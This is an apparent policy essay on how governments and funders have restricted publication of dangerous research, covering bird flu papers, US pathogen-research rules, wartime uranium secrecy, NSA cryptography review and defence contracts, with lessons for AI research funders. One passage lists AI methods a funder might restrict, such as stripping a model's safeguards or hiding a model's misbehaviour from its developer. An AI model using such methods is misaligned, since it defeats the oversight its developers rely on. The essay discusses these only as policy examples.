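The United States reviewed Fouchier's paper as the funder of the research, and the Dutch government reviewed it separately under export controls. Dutch officials held that sending the manuscript to a journal in the United States was an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier at first intended to publish without one, but he applied under protest in April 2012 and received it within days. Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that no licence had been necessary. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court read that exemption narrowly and sided with the government. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds,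 without settling whether the paper had needed a licence.

People who favour openness see the episode as proof that partial publication doesn't work. *Nature* adopted a general policy in 2012 against removing key findings from papers or sending them only to selected readers. Campbell argued that redaction stops other scientists from checking the work and building on it, and that young researchers may stay out of the field if they are unsure whether they will be able to publish.

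Imperiale, who sat on the NSABB during the dispute, said that few editors or reviewers are trained to recognise dangerous work, so it is unfair to rely on journals, and funders should identify risky projects before they begin. Relman, who also sat on the board at the time, described a system that would speed information to people who could use it to reduce the danger and slow it for everyone else, on the understanding that all of it would eventually become public.

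The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Campbell objects mostly to a channel that would have had to be invented in a few weeks, with two famous papers waiting, while Relman proposes setting one up beforehand. The case is strong evidence against improvising a channel but weak evidence about how a prepared one would perform, because nobody had prepared one. Nobody can say whether the delay of about six months made the world safer.

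### Publication plans as a term of funding

On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the US government issued a policy on dual use research of concern (DURC). It told federal agencies to search the life-science work they funded for projects that used any of fifteen dangerous agents or toxins and that could produce any of seven effects, which largely followed the Fink committee's list. A project that met both tests then went to an assessment of whether someone could directly misapply its results to cause serious, widespread harm.

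If the answer was yes, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a risk-mitigation plan. The plan could add safety measures or change the experiments. Under guidance quoted by the National Academies, it could also settle where and how researchers would report their results, including the content, the timing and possibly "the extent of distribution of the information". The agency could then write the plan into the terms of the grant, making any limits on publication a condition of funding. The parties would negotiate these limits for each project, ideally while there was still time to change the work.

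If no plan was good enough, the policy also allowed an agency to ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily, have the research classified, or refuse or end the funding. Classification was drastic, since most university laboratories have neither the cleared staff nor the secure rooms to continue a classified project. But the policy gave agencies no power to forbid publication of results without classifying them, and researchers could refuse a redaction request at the risk of losing the grant.

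A second policy, which took effect in September 2015, made universities responsible for finding these projects first. Each institution needed a review committee and a named contact, and could lose federal funds if it didn't comply. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that, of eighteen comments on whether to widen the scope, eleven supported keeping or narrowing it and seven supported widening it. Two supported adding computer-only experiments. One suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that could produce one of the seven effects. The Office kept the list of fifteen agents on the grounds that many institutions were new to this kind of review. It also left out computer-only experiments.

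The short list made the rules easy to apply, since a laboratory manager could quickly check whether the lab had any of the fifteen agents. But it also meant that researchers could easily fall outside the rules without intending to. Several speakers at the National Academies' meetings called the scope both too broad and too narrow, because much work with listed agents is harmless, while a new technique used on an unlisted agent may be dangerous. The policy also didn't cover institutions without federal life-science funding.

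The system depended on researchers recognising when it applied to them, but many didn't know the rules existed. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that few colleagues in a highly regarded department were familiar with the NSABB or with DURC, and that many thought the regulations were for people working on obviously worrying problems. His account covers only one department and is from memory.

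### What the reviews caught

There seems to be no regular public count of the projects that the two DURC policies covered, or of the papers that changed because of them. The available figures concern the NSABB, journals and the funding pause of 2014, and they describe different things:

| Where reviewers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| The NSABB, 2004 to 2017 | Six manuscripts reviewed |
| *Nature*, 2015 and 2016 | Six papers needed a technical assessment; none rejected because of the risk |
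| Survey of 155 journals, 2011 | 5.8% had reviewed dual-use research in the previous five years |
| Survey of 127 chief editors, 2012 | Eleven had experience of biosecurity review; none had ever refused a paper on those grounds |
| Federal funding pause, 2014 | 18 projects stopped at first; seven later exempted |

The figures for journals and the board come from the National Academies, and those for the pause come from the Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress.

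An editor's record of no refusals could mean that dangerous papers are very rare, that editors don't recognise them, or that authors remove the worst details before submitting. The surveys don't show which. Only 39% of the journals approached in 2011 replied, and 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use research, so many probably had no procedure for noticing a problem. The figures do suggest that when journals review finished manuscripts for danger, they almost never refuse one.

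The clearer change was that the government shifted its controls from papers to funding proposals. After the H5N1 dispute, the US health department began to review certain bird flu experiments before funding them. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new abilities, like spreading more easily. These measures were meant mainly to prevent an accidental escape, which is a danger whether or not anyone publishes the results. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on how departments should review such projects, and the pause ended later that year.

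Supporters see the US framework as a serious achievement, and Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that it was arguably the most rigorous system in the world for overseeing pathogen research. Wolinetz also said that each policy took years of consultation but was still a reaction to the obvious threat at the time. This helps explain why the rules suited the controversy that had prompted them better than the one that followed.

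In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have combined the rules for DURC and for enhanced pathogens. Universities spent a year preparing for it to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, in Executive Order 14292, President Trump directed officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

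The replacement was due in early September 2025 but arrived more than ten months late. For much of that time, researchers could not be sure whether the older DURC policies still applied.

### The policy of July 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 28 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the label "dual use research of concern" (DURC) and the list of agents, and applies to work with any biological agent.

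The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These closely resemble the Fink committee's list but replace weaponisation with two others: making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines broadly enough to include an information hazard. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or with institutions or people of concern abroad.

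Work that only might produce one of the outcomes may still receive money, after review. The steps are roughly these:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher states in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it may, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
2. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan.
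3. A single review body for the whole government studies the plan and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
4. If the agency funds the project, the plan becomes part of the terms, and the university committee checks every year that the researchers are following it.

The policy describes the review body as "independent" and "third-party", although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish their names. Each year it can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered "no" at the first step. RAND's form ends at a "no" if managers agree, without any audit, and an AI funder could add one cheaply.

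The policy has little on publication and does not require anyone in government to approve a manuscript. A risk-mitigation plan may include "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission" and other controls on how the team shares information, which bind the researchers once they accept the grant. If a journal asks authors to identify work covered by the policy in their cover letters, they must describe their precautions, any information-related measures required by the grant, and the status of the university's review. The policy only invites journals to consider stricter review of their own. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the US health preparedness agency, states that the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish.

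One sentence in the policy could apply more broadly. It says institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security", as well as laboratory safety, business secrets or personal privacy. The policy doesn't say who decides what compromises national security or how a researcher could contest the decision. A cautious university might hold papers back because of that sentence, while another might overlook it.

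If a funded project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report the change, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. This is a harsh penalty for failing to recognise the change, given how much experts disagree about what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

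Recipients also risk a lawsuit. Each grant or contract must require the recipient to confirm that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. The wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can bring such cases and keep part of the proceeds. A defendant can normally argue that the government would have paid anyway, but the new term makes that argument much harder. A postdoctoral researcher who believes that a supervisor lied on the form would have a financial reason to report it. This partly solves a problem with publication clauses, which is that only the team may know what it has found.

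### Computational work and the missing guidance

The policy's ban does not cover work done entirely on computers, such as building models and software or even using them to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that a computer helped design. The White House also promises an interagency group to monitor developments in AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to AI's risks without calling for a ban on its use in hazardous biology.

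Suppose a federally funded laboratory trains a model that proposes changes to a virus and then wants to release the weights. Under this policy, the laboratory would need the review body's approval to test one of the model's suggestions but not to release the model, because releasing it does not involve making the virus. This distinction is easy to administer and concentrates scrutiny on the step at which a virus could escape, but it does not stop someone with a laboratory elsewhere from downloading the model and using it.

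The policy gave the agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. It gives two different deadlines for their detailed guidance, 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November; the 180-day deadline is 16 January 2027. As of early December, there was no sign of a public announcement of either the body or the guidance, though the agencies may have made progress without announcing it.

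Researchers bear the delay. According to NIH, projects it has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist, so government inaction has the same effect as a refusal. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that forty projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics quoted in the article point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

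Those cases illustrate the drawback of dropping the list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move towards judging research by its potential consequences. That makes sense in principle, because a dangerous result can come from a little-known microbe, but scientists now have to predict consequences where they once checked a list. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, warned that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training to do such work safely rather than risk prohibiting research that could prevent or treat disease.

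### What an AI funder could borrow

The Fink committee's list is a good model for the annex to an AI publication clause. It names outcomes in a few plain words, and most scientists can tell whether a plan is aimed at one of them. An AI funder could list, for example, methods that strip a model's safeguards, let a model carry out a cyberattack without help, or hide a model's misbehaviour from its developer.

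The list of agents is harder to adapt to AI. Under the DURC policies, the seven effects mattered only to biologists who worked with one of the fifteen agents. Anthrax's properties have changed little since 2012, so its entry didn't need frequent revision. AI researchers use the same general-purpose models for harmless and harmful projects, and a model that seemed alarming two years ago may be weaker than one anyone can now download. A funder could limit its clause to work on models above some level of ability, or to methods that work on publicly available weights, but either limit would need constant revision. Without a limit, the clause would rely on broad outcomes, like the 2026 policy under which tuberculosis projects stalled.

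The biggest difference is what a reader needs besides the paper. To repeat Fouchier's work, someone would have needed a virus, a high-containment laboratory, ferrets and considerable skill. US law also restricts who may hold the most dangerous agents, and the record is fairly reassuring. According to the National Academies, about 10,000 people worked with such agents between 2004 and 2010, and the authorities received no reports of theft and one report of a lost shipment, out of 3,412 shipments. A biologist who publishes a hazardous method can therefore count on a second barrier. To use the AI team's edit, someone would need a copy of the weights, which may be free, and a rented computer.

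AI funders shouldn't copy biology's exemption for computational work. The White House can exempt computer models because somebody still has to make the organism, and the rules apply at that point. Most AI research has no later physical step, so a literal translation of the policy would exempt nearly everything an AI funder pays for, including the team's edited model.

However, AI developers can sometimes fix the weakness a paper reveals. Once the bird flu papers were out, health laboratories could watch for the mutations, but nobody could quickly make everyone immune. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, so a short delay in publishing a method could do more good in AI than it would have done for H5N1. The company can't force the update on copies that people have already downloaded.

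Funders of AI research could adopt several of biology's procedures. A funder could agree on a communication plan before a risky project starts, require researchers to pause work and give notice within 24 hours of an unexpected dangerous result, and audit some of the projects whose researchers reported no hazard. It could also ask authors to disclose any restrictions when they submit to a conference. That last step would do little about preprints, which machine-learning researchers rely on even more heavily than biologists do. Preprints already troubled biologists in 2016, when the editor Inder Verma asked the National Academies what anyone could do about material that is public before outside review.

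A private foundation would have weaker means of enforcement. The False Claims Act protects federal money, so a foundation would have to rely on its contract and on refusing future grants. Even the US government has limited power over research it doesn't pay for. The 2026 policy requires institutions that take federal life-science funds to report dangerous work paid for by others, but it can only "strongly encourage" institutions that take none to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would require a new law, according to the policy.

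## Deciding secrecy in advance: classified, cryptographic and defence-funded research

American rules for pathogen research keep reviewers involved from the proposal onwards, because a harmless project can become dangerous during the work. Defence agencies usually try to decide just once, before they fund a project, whether it will be secret or open, and the researchers then expect that decision to hold until the project ends.

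If officials decide on secrecy in advance, a doctoral student can find out before joining a project whether the thesis will be public, and a university can turn the money down. If review comes only at the end, the same student may work for three years without knowing. But officials who decide early have to guess what the research will find, as they do in any proposal review.

### What classification asks of a researcher

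Classification is the strictest form of secrecy decided in advance. US officials can mark information as confidential, secret or top secret, but private foundations can't. Under a 2009 order by President Obama, officials may classify scientific matters that relate to national security if they can identify or describe the damage they expect from disclosure. They may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012, *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*).

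A researcher on a classified project needs a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating their background. Even with a clearance, they can see only the information they need for the job, a rule known as "need to know". The work takes place in approved rooms and on approved computers, and nearby colleagues may not know what it is about. The researcher may publish only what the agency releases.

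These duties continue after the job ends. Kraemer and Gostin note that the government can block disclosures by people who have left its service, and those who have handled the most sensitive material usually have to spend the rest of their lives submitting their writing on the subject for review. A university AI team that took on a classified project would have to start again with different people and move its experiments to other machines. Most foreign students couldn't take part, and few outsiders could check the results.

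### How physicists withheld the uranium papers

The best-known case of scientists keeping their own results secret began without any classification. In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared this possibility for years and wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea with him.

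Szilard and a few friends worked out a scheme that spring. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing, and the physicists would share manuscripts privately with laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading American and British physicists agreed, and Fermi went along reluctantly. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart pieced this history together from letters and interviews.

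Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it, since as far as they knew it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit and research money to people who did publish, and a mistaken press release had led them to think the key finding was already public in America. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

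A second attempt succeeded in 1940, when the war had changed many minds. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, released in August 1945, describes the procedure, which was voluntary throughout. Journal editors sent Breit any uranium paper they had doubts about, he usually circulated it among a subcommittee of physicists, and the editor was then told whether to print it.

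Breit tried to limit what authors would lose by withholding their work. Sensitive papers still went to a limited number of colleagues, and he told editors that he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested a fund to supplement the salaries of young physicists who were not yet well known, since withholding a paper hurt them most. An AI funder could set up a similar fund.

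The most valuable secret was a measurement Fermi and Herbert Anderson made in spring 1940, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the number, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked for secrecy. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggests that publishing the number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding it could hardly have turned out better, but the benefit depended on the German error, which nobody in New York could have foreseen.

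Another important result got out in June 1940, when *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on making a new element, neptunium, from uranium. This was the first step on the route to plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest way to build a bomb. Only weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper describing that route. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen that their work had anything to do with fission. They would therefore have honestly answered "no" on a form asking whether their project could be dangerous.

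The withheld papers came out after the war. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, listed 18 letters and articles for release, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium. The journal had received them in early 1941 and printed them in April 1946. Despite the five-year delay, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan got credit for the work and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1951.

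Even then Tate was unsure who could approve the release. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, thought further delay would only harm research but wanted to check "every possible way" because of the spy scare. Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's declassification committee, replied that Tate had no legal duty to ask anyone but that it would be prudent to do so. A clause with an end date would have made these inquiries unnecessary.

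### What the silence gave away

Readers could see that the papers had stopped. TIME reported during the war that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that *Physical Review* had so little open research left to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for new work on fission, found none from Britain, the United States or Germany, and concluded that all three were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, and Stalin promptly started one, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026).

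The story is probably oversimplified. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Georgy Flerov*). The Kremlin also had better evidence than missing journal articles, because Soviet intelligence had reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) credits those reports with raising official interest. Four months before the invasion, the Soviet scientist Maslov had already argued for military work on uranium, using foreign papers that were mostly published openly (*About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, 1941).

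The silence confirmed something Soviet leaders could learn in other ways, and it didn't reveal the carbon measurement or Turner's route. Still, a funder that suddenly stops a group from publishing on one subject shows rivals where to look. If AI labs announced that they were withholding material, and why, as Navaie proposes, rivals wouldn't need to infer it as Flyorov did. The announcements are meant to keep reviewers honest, and a funder could reduce this drawback by describing the restriction in general terms.

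The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy the default for a whole subject. It let a new commission regulate "restricted data", a category that Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes as new and sweeping. Lawyers call some nuclear research "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody produces it, before any official has looked at it.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

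For nearly thirty years the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States. In the mid-1970s academics began to publish strong cryptographic methods, which they thought businesses would need as computers spread. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt these methods and become harder to spy on.

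The National Security Agency (NSA) already had a chance to identify sensitive cryptography research in advance, because it commented on proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF). It approved a proposal from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used the money to help develop RSA, the system that later secured most encrypted internet traffic. The NSA's reviewers were among the best cryptographers in the world, and the proposal was a short document in their own field. Yet according to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), it "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

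The next proposals got more attention. Leonard Adleman, who had invented RSA with Rivest and Adi Shamir, applied to the NSF for a new grant. In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF that openly publishing the project's probable results would seriously harm national security. Inman sent a similar letter about a proposal from Rivest and suggested that both researchers talk to the NSA about funding. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the NSF told Adleman that it couldn't support the cryptographic part of his project, and Inman telephoned to offer NSA money. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify the work.

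The NSF gave way in December 1980 and funded Adleman, but on a publication condition. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reprints it. It worked like this:

1. The researcher had to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might need classification.
2. The NSF could review the result before the researcher released it.
3. The researcher had to hold the result back during the review, but for no more than sixty days.
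4. If the government classified the result, the researcher had to help secure the notes and papers.

The NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would have passed a worrying result to an agency that could. Two agencies had fought over the clause, but it was fairly mild. The project was open unless it produced such a result, and the researcher could publish if the government missed its deadline. MIT still objected. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it found the NSF's wording unnecessary and contrary to MIT policy. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had agreed on different terms.

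### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA also wanted to see papers that no federal grant had paid for. Inman first sought a law like the one for atomic energy, but by the agency's own account the bill was "dead on arrival". The American Council on Education, a university association, then formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

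The group rejected compulsory review. None of its members had obtained a clearance for the task, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed, and they expected a voluntary scheme to get more cooperation. In 1981 they settled on a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any change it wanted as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

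George Davida, a computer scientist who had received a secrecy order on a patent application in 1978, was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step to a compulsory one. An NSF advisory panel called the review unnecessary and likely to damage American research.

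The NSA objected to very little. Wallerstein reports that it had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and thought two affected national security, and that everyone involved was satisfied with how it resolved those two. Landau reports that it handled 35 papers and suggested "minor changes" in two. On either count, if the government had declared the whole subject secret, it would have suppressed more than fifteen harmless papers for each one that worried its experts. The true ratio is uncertain because authors chose whether to take part, and those with the most sensitive work may have stayed away.

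Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The reviewers used cryptography daily and knew what would hurt them. AI has none of these advantages. The funder with sixty grants in the earlier example would have to read 240 manuscripts a year, more than twice what all of cryptography produced in 1982.

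The NSA's own complaint was that it received papers at the same time as the journals did, so a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published before anyone could stop it. It expected this danger to grow as companies drew more people into the field. The scheme, which depended on a small research community, lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had exploded.

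The NSA then relied more on technical standards and research funding, where it needed less cooperation from authors. According to the agency's history, Inman secured a promise from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate grants with the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that funders often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders can hardly tell how much research this stopped. A decision made this early can attract little attention, because a refused grant leaves no censored paper to protest.

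Inman became less worried over time. Companies and foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than expected, and the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. By 2014 he said the more interesting question would have been how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect American companies and the government. The NSA had misjudged Rivest's proposal before the research was done and, by its former director's account, still overestimated the damage once it could read the papers.

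### Classification or nothing

Wallerstein's account was an appendix to a larger study, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after its chairman, the physicist Dale Corson. The Defense Department and the NSF feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build better weapons, and had asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the government needed tighter control of scientific information. The report concluded that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

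Three years later President Reagan turned that finding into policy with a directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification. The agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before making an award, and must periodically review its grants for possible classification.

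The policy gives researchers a clear choice between accepting a classified project with all its burdens and doing open work without official supervision. An agency that wants secrecy has to justify it under the classification rules and pay for guards and secure rooms, which should discourage it from restricting papers merely because they make officials nervous.

The directive, however, forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes", and those statutes include the export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, described this as a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. Congress later changed those laws, and COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it had moved all satellites, including those built for research, out of the Commerce Department's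 export regime. University scientists who had treated their instruments as open science faced tighter rules, although NSDD-189 was still in force.

### Labels between open and secret

Agencies never fully accepted that research had to be either classified or open. A 1984 directive told them to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information without defining it precisely, and the dispute over that phrase helped to produce NSDD-189. In 1986 the President's national security adviser, John Poindexter, broadened "sensitive" to cover information that could affect any federal interest. The White House withdrew that policy the next year, but the Energy Department was still using the same definition in 2003, according to *Publication Restrictions in Federal Research Contracts* (Dreier, 2003).

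Other agencies invented their own terms. In 1995 the Navy told its staff to treat all unclassified information it processed as sensitive. By 1997 federal agencies were using at least 52 markings on unclassified documents. A researcher whose contract mentioned "sensitive" results could therefore learn very little from the word.

In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to bring these markings into a single system of "controlled unclassified information". Two years later, Kraemer and Gostin found that restrictions on such information had become more common in research, and that no court had ruled directly on whether an agency could use them to suppress a funded paper. The label didn't by itself exempt a government record from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency that wanted to be sure of keeping a biological result secret would have had to classify it.

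Defence contracts can restrict publication more directly. One standard clause forbids a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about any part of the contract without the agency's written approval. The clause doesn't require the information to be dangerous, so it can stop a paper on a harmless result. A university that signs as the contractor apparently needs approval for every paper from the project.

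Some universities have refused the award, but Dreier describes several alternatives. The university can ask the agency to delete the clause or to approve all publications from the project in advance. A university that works as a subcontractor has more room to negotiate, because the main contractor need only pass on a "similar" restriction. In one case, the university negotiated to replace the approval requirement with a duty to send results to the agency for comment thirty days before release.

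The Defense Department's own policy supported the universities. Under rules from 1987, research done on campus with money from two budget categories, "research" and "exploratory development", normally counts as fundamental, except in rare cases where it would probably reveal how military systems perform or how to make technologies that are critical to defence. An official can apply this test in minutes, but it is a very crude way to sort research in advance, because the funding category and the place where the work is done don't indicate what the researchers will discover.

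After the attacks of September 2001, contracts became more restrictive. Brickley's *Contract conflicts* reports that Duke University had seen about one contract a year with prepublication review for fundamental research, then received four within months and three or four more after that. In early 2002 the Defense Department circulated a draft that would have required approval before researchers discussed or published the findings of any unclassified research it paid for. Academics objected, and the department withdrew it. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, had confirmed in November 2001 that NSDD-189 was still government policy. The department has also reaffirmed it in a memorandum to its contracting officials, which the Association of American Universities posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

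Universities had won the argument over policy, but they still had to check each contract for the disclosure clause. Dreier found that agencies would remove it for one university and propose it to another in apparently similar circumstances. A research office with an experienced lawyer probably got better terms.

### How a restriction can bring in export controls

A publication clause can also have an effect that neither side intended under US export rules, which require a licence to send certain weapons-related or dual-use technology abroad. The rules cover technical data as well as equipment, and telling a foreign national about controlled data counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. Officials have applied the rules to talks at open scientific meetings there, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records.

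Universities seldom notice these rules because fundamental research is exempt. Limits on the bird flu papers would have put that exemption at risk. Suppose the hypothetical AI team studies a technology on a control list, and its funder insists on a right to forbid publication. The university may lose the exemption because the team is no longer free to publish its results. The team's leader might then need a licence to show the data to a doctoral student from abroad, even in a weekly group meeting, although the clause was meant only to keep one dangerous recipe off the internet.

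A project that involves no controlled technology needs no exemption, and a funder that may only comment leaves the researchers free to publish. Dreier described the rules as they stood in 2003, and lawmakers have considered AI technology on and off since then, so a funder should ask an export lawyer to read its clause before offering it.

Other countries' export rules could create a similar incentive. China, for example, has restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020. If such rules exempted methods that were already public, a laboratory that had published a listed method could discuss it freely with foreign colleagues, while one that had withheld it for safety reasons might need a licence to share it with trusted groups abroad. Publishing would then be less trouble than withholding, at least for researchers who want to work across borders.

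### Sorting a project before its result exists

For some AI projects, it is easy to decide on secrecy in advance. If a funder pays for a tool that finds and exploits software flaws without human help, everyone knows at the start what a successful result could do. The funder can choose the staff, the computers and who will receive the results before work begins, and applicants who want to publish can go elsewhere.

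The hypothetical team's project is harder to judge in advance, because its proposal would have given an official no more reason for alarm than Rivest's gave the NSA. Making every such project secret would keep the team's discovery from spreading, but it would also shut out students and outside experts who might improve a large part of safety research, most of it harmless.

A funder also cannot easily make research secret after it produces an unexpected result. Breit's committee did so for uranium research within weeks, but the country was preparing for war, few laboratories could do the work, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. Machine-learning researchers can post a paper or a model without going through an editor.

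Funders should probably decide at the start to keep exploratory work open, but require researchers to report surprising results. Adleman's grant is a better model than classification or the defence disclosure clause, because it left ordinary results alone and limited the delay to sixty days. It still depended on the researcher to recognise a dangerous result, which McMillan and Abelson did not do. A funder can reduce that risk by having someone outside the project read its interim results, since a colleague from another field may see a use the researchers missed.

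Adleman's grant did not have to specify what would happen after sixty days, because the government could by law either classify the result or allow its publication. A private foundation cannot classify research, so its agreement needs to state what may happen when the sixty days end: publication, publication without the details needed to reproduce the result, or release only to named recipients for a limited time.

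## Legal limits and university rules on publication conditions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a US agency's power to keep an unclassified result out of print. Courts count scientific papers as speech, so a court may refuse to enforce an agency's publication condition even if a university has signed it. A private foundation doesn't face this limit because the First Amendment protects speech against the government.

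### Prior restraint and unconstitutional conditions

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts strongly presume that such measures are unconstitutional, because the public never hears the speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

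The government had slightly more success with technical information in 1979, when the Energy Department won an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Kraemer and Gostin, the information was already in the public domain, and the court lifted the injunction after the article appeared elsewhere.

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government doesn't have to give anyone a grant, but it can't make a grant depend on the recipient giving up a constitutional right. The doctrine is hard to apply because the government may also decide what it is paying for. For example, a health department that pays for anti-smoking leaflets can insist that they oppose smoking. Courts have to decide whether an agency is only describing what it wants to buy or is using the money to control other speech.

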